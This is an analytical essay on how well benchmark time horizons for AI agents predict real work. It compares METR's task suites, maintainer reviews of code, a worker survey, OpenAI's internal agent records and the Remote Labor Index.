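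Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may fail a different fix that works equally well. METR checked for this by showing maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues. On these three projects, then, the tests were far more often too lenient than too strict.

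Replacing tests with people introduces another kind of error, because reviewers can disagree about the same work. When METR had people score solutions to issues in its own repository, different maintainers' scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, but different contractors' scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. Reviewers who know the project are much more consistent but also the scarcest.

### A horizon for acceptable work

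The review results allow a rough estimate of the horizon for acceptable work. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours when scored by tests, and its success rate falls by the usual 0.6 in log-odds with each doubling of task length. The drop from 56% passing to 32% acceptable is about 1.0 in log-odds, or 1.7 doublings. If the same drop applied at every task length, the model's horizon for acceptable work would be about 38 minutes.

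| What counts as success | Share of attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 56% | 2 h |
| Acceptable after one round of comments (assumed) | 44% | 68 min |
| Acceptable at once, adjusted for reviewers' strictness | 32% | 38 min |
| Acceptable at once, without the adjustment | 21% | 20 min |

The second row assumes that a maintainer's comments would make half of the rejected changes acceptable. Nobody has measured that share, although it makes a large difference to the result. Each round of comments also takes some of the maintainer's time.

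These figures depend on how rejection varies with length. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every length, even a model that passed every test would have only half its work accepted, so it would have no 50% horizon, however long its horizon on tests. A constant share is unlikely, because a one-line fix has less room for bad style than a 500-line feature. Rejection may well become more common as changes grow, and then a correction based on 17-line changes would be too small for a day-long project. METR also asked its maintainers to estimate how long each job would take them, which is the information needed to tell whether rejection rises with length.

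For now, a threefold to sixfold reduction is a reasonable guess for small repairs by models up to late 2025. It is about as large as the reduction from raising the threshold to 80% but has a different cause. Rerunning an agent may help if it failed by chance, but not if it always ignores the project's conventions.

### Designing evaluations and grading arguments

Maintainers judge programs whose behaviour people can test, but in the two judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026, the quality of the result is a matter of opinion. One task was to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful. The other was to grade philosophical arguments, and people did better than the models.

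Choosing questions worth asking and recognising bad arguments both matter for automating AI research, but neither can be checked automatically. This also makes them hard to train. A model can practise on thousands of programming problems because a test scores every attempt, but researchers may need months to learn whether a new research direction was worth pursuing.

Models improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the work of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to run, so this rating is consistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful.

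The two findings illustrate why a time horizon is ill-suited to such work. METR calculates a horizon from passes and fails. If a design must be useful to pass, a model that produces no useful designs has no measurable horizon, and neither does a successor whose designs are much better but still not useful. Once a few designs pass, a horizon will appear suddenly, although the improvement was gradual. If designs only have to meet the lower standard, the latest models might already have a horizon for this work, and the result would depend more on the choice of standard than on the models' performance.

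Ratings can show gradual improvement, but they have no natural unit. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could correspond to one doubling of the time horizon or to five. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

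The philosophy result is also hard to place on the scale. Grading an argument presumably takes a person minutes or hours, while the best models have a 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers. If length determined difficulty, they should grade arguments very reliably. But a model could do worse than people and still succeed more than half the time, for example by agreeing with expert judgments 80% of the time when people agree 90% of the time. The result shows that people still do better on some short tasks, but it doesn't show how long the models' horizon is on those tasks.

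### Witkin's objection

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that METR's tasks are too contrived to reveal much about real work. He relies largely on METR's own list of differences between the two: the tasks have automatic scoring, no other agents, few limits on resources, little penalty for single mistakes and an environment that stays the same. He points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made this its main result.

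The 30% partly reflects task length, since METR's messier tasks also tend to take longer. Success on the messier tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points, so it must have reached at least 40% by May 2025. But Witkin could have made a stronger argument, because no task scored above 8 for messiness, and even the half he calls the most realistic is tidy compared with writing a research paper.

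His critics answer that a suite of tidy tasks can still measure the rate of progress, because an error of the same proportion on every task leaves the doubling time unchanged, as with errors in the human times. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the forecast capabilities would arrive just under two years late at the original doubling time, or one year late at the recent one.

Witkin replies that the flaws don't affect every task equally. One of his examples is that models may have seen some answers in training. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite to METR's records. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. If every model had memorised the same answers, the horizons would be too long but their growth would be about right. But if newer models have memorised more, horizons will grow faster than ability.

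Leaving out the public part of METR's later suite changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%, which is somewhat reassuring on this point. ErnestScribbler's robustness check is less relevant here because it used the same tidy tasks, so it could not show how fast models improve on messy ones.

So the reply to Witkin works only if messiness reduces the horizons of old and new models by the same factor. That can't be assumed, but researchers can test it.

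### A constant factor or a second dimension

Messiness can be added to METR's formula as one more term:

logit p = a − b·log₂(t) − c·m

Here m is the number of messy features and c is how much each one lowers the log-odds of success. Setting the left side to zero gives the 50% horizon on tasks with m features:

horizon = 2^(a/b) ÷ 2^(c·m/b)

The first part is the horizon on perfectly tidy tasks, and the second is the reduction due to messiness. If b and c are the same for every system, messiness divides all horizons by the same number, so the ranking and the doubling time don't change.

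If messiness affects some systems more than others, their ranking can differ between tidy and messy tasks. In an invented example, system A has a four-hour horizon on tidy tasks and loses half a doubling with each messiness feature, while system B has a two-hour horizon and loses a quarter of a doubling.

| Messy features | A's horizon | B's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 h | 2 h |
| 4 | 1 h | 1 h |
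| 8 | 15 min | 30 min |
| 12 | 4 min | 15 min |

METR's average task has about three features, so A would rank first on its suite, but a laboratory choosing a system for open-ended research should prefer B.

Models could also rank the same on tidy and messy tasks while their horizons grow at different rates. If horizons double every four months on tidy tasks and every eight months on messy ones, then over two years they grow 64-fold on tidy tasks and 8-fold on messy ones. Newer models would lead on both, but a forecast for messy work based on tidy tasks would greatly overestimate the rate of progress.

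Models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, which supports a constant factor. Kwa and colleagues calculated how much better or worse each model did on each task than its horizon predicted, and these differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models. The correlation would be near zero if each model had its own separate weaknesses. Features such as messiness can therefore make a task harder than its length suggests without changing the order of the models. But 0.38 is well below 1, so individual models' strengths and weaknesses could still differ considerably.

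The maintainers' reviews are also compatible with a constant factor. METR found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, but part of that difference would occur even if review lowered every model's log-odds by the same amount. With a reduction of 1.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 32% on the tests would become 14%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 66% would become 42%. The gap between test scores and acceptance would grow from 17 to 24 points in about 15 months, or roughly six points a year.

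The remainder is less than one standard error. The estimate also depends on the sample, since the gap widened by 21 points a year on one project and narrowed by 12 on another. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the widening fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The reviews therefore give no good reason to think progress on writing acceptable code was slower than progress on passing tests, but they are too imprecise to rule out a considerable difference.

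Comparisons between companies, by contrast, fit the idea of a second dimension, because human review found differences between models with similar test scores. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. It also attributed most of the progress from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 to better code quality, although Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more issues.

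Some work has no tests at all. The engineer at emptysqua.re thinks the most important question about a month-long task is whether a reliable check exists, and expects models to complete half of such tasks within five years if it does. On that view, whether a check exists matters more than the other fifteen messy features, because agents can practise and correct only work that has one. The judgment tasks of November 2026 fit this view, though METR has too few of them to compare rates of progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from companies' internal figures that horizons on real work are falling further behind those projected from benchmarks, which a constant factor would not produce.

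The evidence supports a roughly constant factor for short software tasks with tests, at least when comparing models released years apart. Code quality already looks like a separate ability when the choice is between models released at about the same time. Neither possibility has been properly tested for open-ended research.

A test of how messiness affects AI systems would give several of them the same task in a tidy and a messy version, and time people on both. METR did this once, with a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents. In the messy version, METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and gave less information about which report to look for. People's working time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. Based on the usual relationship between human time and success rate, o1's success rate should have fallen from 34% to about 21%, but it rose to 50%. The original instructions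 mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. In the messy version, o1 had no name to search for and looked more widely.

This task shows that a complication can slow people down and help a model, but one task can't show how messiness usually affects agents. Testing models from different companies and years on a few dozen such pairs would show whether all the models lose about the same number of doublings.

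## Worker surveys and records of real work

METR builds or chooses its tasks so that it can score them reliably. Two other sources use work people already do, and their results differ on how much AI's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer. In a large survey of workers, AI models did only slightly worse on tasks that take a person a week than on tasks that take an hour. In OpenAI's records of its researchers' requests, success falls with task length about as fast as it does on METR's tasks, but agents begin to fail on much shorter tasks.

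### Workers rate the answers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took their tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could cut working time by at least 10%, and collected 12,078 written examples of 6,648 such tasks. Each prompt contained all the information needed. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example in no more than 700 words.

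People with experience of the job then said how long the task takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9, as a hypothetical manager would. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 means it is better than that. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers got at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9.

For the lowest of these standards, the fitted curve is

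logit p(T) = 1.02 − 0.27·log₁₀(T)

where T is the human time in minutes. Each tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's 2025 data in the same way, the drop was 1.08. The last column of the table shows a curve with that steeper slope, set to match the survey's 60% at about three hours.

| Human time of the task | Survey's curve | Same level, METR's slope |
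|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 57% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 49% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 31% |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that progress on occupational tasks looks like a tide, with success rates rising a little at every task length. This happens when the curve of success rate against task length is flat. When the curve is steep, a modest improvement takes models from usually failing to usually succeeding at tasks of a certain length, which they call a crashing wave.

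A time horizon is almost meaningless on a curve this flat. The 50% horizon would be about 100 hours if a 7 or higher counts as success, 2.6 hours if only an 8 or 9 counts, and a fifth of a second if only a 9 counts. With 7 as the minimum, the 80% horizon would be under three seconds. All of these horizons come from the same models' answers, and the success rates behind them differ by far less than the horizons do.

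The slope also varied between occupations. In about half of the 22 groups, success fell measurably with task length, most steeply in personal care and service (−0.39). In the rest, including law and healthcare, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any group, at 49.8%, but the models did not do measurably worse on longer ones.

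### Whether the survey makes the curve too flat

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their curve was flatter than METR's. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that models nearly always pass, which could make its curve steeper, but leaving out the shortest tasks changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Pooling models of different ability can flatten a curve, but with few exceptions the curves for individual models were not much steeper. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve. To explain the whole difference, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which is a lot for someone judging a familiar job, but smaller errors could still explain part of it.

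The mix of occupations doesn't explain the difference either. Computer and mathematical jobs are the closest to METR's tasks, and their slope in the survey was −0.29.

The text-only format is a more likely cause. The computer and mathematical tasks take people 20 hours on average, and the model answers in at most 700 words. In 20 hours, a programmer usually produces something longer, such as a tested program. The prompt also supplies all the facts, whereas a worker may spend much of a long task collecting them. Suppose the prompt leaves half an hour of work from a one-hour task and five hours from a 100-hour task. The recorded times then differ by a factor of 100, but the remaining work differs only by a factor of ten, so a true slope of −0.54 would be measured as −0.27.

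The word limit probably did not flatten the curve. If it hurt any answers, it should have hurt those to long tasks most, which would have made the curve steeper, and 84% of answers stayed below 600 words. But using GPT-4 to select the tasks may have flattened the curve, if it screened out the long tasks that language models are worst at.

Lenient raters would flatten the curve if they missed more errors in long tasks than in short ones. Equal leniency would raise measured success at every length without flattening the curve. Raters probably did miss more errors in long tasks, since they judged each answer by reading it and did not have to run the program or carry out the plan. Suppose models really succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 20-hour tasks, and raters wrongly accept 10% of the bad one-hour answers and 50% of the bad 20-hour answers. The survey would then record success rates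 of 82% and 70%.

Stricter standards did not make the curve steeper. The slope was −0.26 for ratings of at least 8 and −0.21 for a 9. This is some evidence against the idea that raters were simply generous, but not against the idea that they missed errors, since a rater who overlooks a mistake might give the answer a 9. Having some raters use the answers, or check them against finished human work, would help show whether errors were missed.

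The flat curve may also be partly real. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope can be interpreted as reflecting how many steps in a task depend on earlier ones. Writing twelve lesson plans takes a teacher twelve times as long as writing one, but the twelfth may hardly depend on the first. METR would treat the twelve plans as a short task repeated, while a worker asked how long the job takes would give the total time.

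### Rapid doubling with slow gains

The survey also shows that a short doubling time can be misleading, because success rates may still be improving slowly. In spring 2024, the leading models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the leading models succeeded on more than 70%. The task length at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for late 2026. At the same pace, however, the failure rate would take 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

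Both figures describe the same improvement. A small rise in a nearly flat curve moves the point where it crosses 60% far to the right. With METR's usual slope of 0.6 per doubling, the same gain in log-odds would have given a doubling time of about 20 months. For answers rated 9, the task length doubled even faster, every 1.6 months, while the failure rate fell more slowly, halving every 3.2 to 4.5 years.

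Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that pace continues, they expect models to do 88% to 97% of these text-based tasks at the minimum standard by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

### Records from inside OpenAI

Agents at OpenAI work on the company's own code and experiments, so its records avoid the limits of a written prompt. OpenAI published some of these records on 6 September 2026 in the post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. The tasks were whatever members of its research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff, asked coding agents to do. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. It grouped the rest by an estimate of how long a person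 would need.

Excluding the uncertain tasks could change the success rate substantially. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The classifier may also accept work that a careful reviewer would reject, as automatic tests did in METR's study of maintainers.

Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In these records, success on longer tasks often appears to depend on that direction.

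A follow-up on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gives the rates at which agents succeeded without intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

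The 50% horizon is much longer if successes with help are counted. If half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, the total success rate would have been about 70%. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon would be 15 hours with help and less than three hours without it.

The midpoints of the two ranges, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, are one doubling apart, so they also give a rough slope. Over that doubling, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. The average fall per doubling is 0.6 for METR and only 0.08 for the survey. Human time therefore appears to predict success at OpenAI about as well as it does on METR's tasks, which makes it more likely that the survey's format flattened its curve.

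Two ranges are weak evidence, though. Longer tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones, and anyone who estimates a task's length after seeing the agent struggle will tend to overestimate it, which makes the slope too steep.

The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. If task length alone caused that gap, the human completion times would have to differ 16-fold, assuming the usual slope of METR's curve relating success rate to task length.

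OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Success rates would rise even without better models if researchers learned which jobs agents are good at and delegated those, but would understate progress if they began delegating more ambitious work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the share of users who had made a request that would take a person more than an hour reached 70.2% by May 2026. Requests that would take more than eight hours grew fastest, from a low base. These figures count requests whether or not the agent succeeded, but they suggest that users were becoming more ambitious.

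### Naam's comparison

OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, while Kinniment and colleagues had measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. Naam measured this gap at an 80% success rate and found that horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

The benchmark horizons in this comparison are forecasters' estimates rather than METR measurements, because METR's second suite was unreliable above 16 hours. To estimate a newer model's horizon, forecasters take models that have both a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a METR horizon, fit a line relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon, and extend the line to the newer model's score.

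The ratios of 33 and 41 use index scores matched to the models in each company's records. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times his estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon, about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate of Google's, about 9 minutes.

The 12-minute figure is plausible. Extending OpenAI's October figures along a straight line in log-odds gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, or 31 minutes with METR's average slope. The 50% horizon would be a little over two hours.

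Google's figure has less published support. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, states in its section headings on AI research that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration and that people remain involved as parts of the work become automated. Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. That percentage describes how people and AI share the work, and converting it to a time horizon would require knowing how long the changes would take a person.

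The extrapolated 80% benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours looks too high. METR's best 50% horizon in November was 27 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of only 2.7 to 5.4 hours. Using METR's measurements instead of the extrapolation lowers the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to between 13 and 27. Part of the difference probably comes from METR's harder new tasks, on which an hour of horizon reflects more capability than it did on the old ones.

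### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. The index does fit poorly in places. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same index score, but their horizons differ twofold. A line fitted to models from several companies could therefore make OpenAI's horizons about twice as long as they should be. But a 33-fold error equals five doublings, or 25 index points at about 5 points per doubling, which is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

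Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. This could explain why the ratio for OpenAI is 133 with the best available model but 33 with the matched one. It can't explain the ratio of 33, because that comparison uses OpenAI's own models.

Anthropic has published no success rates broken down by how long tasks take people that are comparable to OpenAI's. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,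 treats METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. But faster gains on clearly defined benchmark tasks don't show how long a real task Anthropic's agents can finish unaided, which is what Naam compares.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Some requests may be impossible for any agent or person, for example because the data don't exist or the researcher's idea doesn't work. These lower the success rate at every task length and shorten an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If 15% of the October tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. If 25% were impossible, it would be 58 minutes. The share is unknown, but OpenAI could estimate it by having researchers attempt a random sample of the failed tasks. That would also give a human success rate on the same work.

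METR and OpenAI may also be counting different people's time. METR's hours are those of contractors new to the code, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the project. If so, the 12-minute horizon can be adjusted using METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. This gives a horizon of 1 to 3.6 hours and shrinks the gap from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The correction is rough, but the difference in whose time is counted could account for a large part of the gap.

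OpenAI also counts a task as unaided only if nobody stepped in. A researcher may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded anyway, to save time or because she has changed her mind, so counting every intervention as a failure understates what the agents could do alone. METR's agents work without such interruptions. OpenAI's count is still the right one for a manager who wants to know how often staff step in.

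### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that real work is falling further behind the forecasts, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If so, a benchmark trend is a poor basis for forecasting progress on real work.

OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check. The table shows two fits to them, one with a separate slope for each month and one with METR's average slope of 0.6 for both.

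| Horizon without intervention | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 50%, slope of 0.6 | 40 min | 2 h 33 min | 3.6 months |
| 80%, slope of 0.6 | 8 min | 31 min | 3.6 months |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon hardly grew, which supports Naam. With a shared slope, both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November. The four percentages are the same in both cases and all are below 50%, so every 80% horizon in the table is an extrapolation to tasks much shorter than those in the two ranges. METR found that a shared slope predicted its own data better, which favours the shared-slope result, but nobody has tested whether the same is true of company records.

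Over seven months, agents' observed unaided success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. Determining whether the gap to the benchmarks also widened requires success rates for tasks of 10 to 30 minutes, measured with the same method in both months.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9. Agents have to deliver the actual files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would find them at least as good as the freelancer's. This standard is closer to the survey's rating of 8 than to its rating of 7.

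In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agents have therefore improved rapidly at paid work that can't be checked by running a test.

An overall score doesn't give a time horizon by itself, because the horizon also depends on how steeply success falls with task length, which can't be worked out from the score. If every project took the median time and success fell by 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length, the horizon would have risen from 10 minutes at a score of 2.5% to 7 hours 40 minutes at 41.3%, doubling every 2.3 months. With the slope from the workers' survey instead, the horizon would be about a billionth of a second at 2.5% and 34 minutes at 41.3%.

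Success may depend more on the kind of project than on its length. An agent that can't produce a usable three-dimensional model will fail both a five-hour design job and a 50-hour one that require it, and both may become possible once it can. A jump from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year could come from agents overcoming a few such obstacles, working reliably for longer, or both.

Results by project length would help distinguish between these explanations. If success on the index falls with length as steeply as on METR's tasks, Fable 5.2 should complete about 69% of three-hour projects and 17% of 50-hour projects. If it falls as gently as in the survey, the figures should be about 45% and 37%. A difference that large should be visible with 240 projects, provided that similar kinds of projects are compared.
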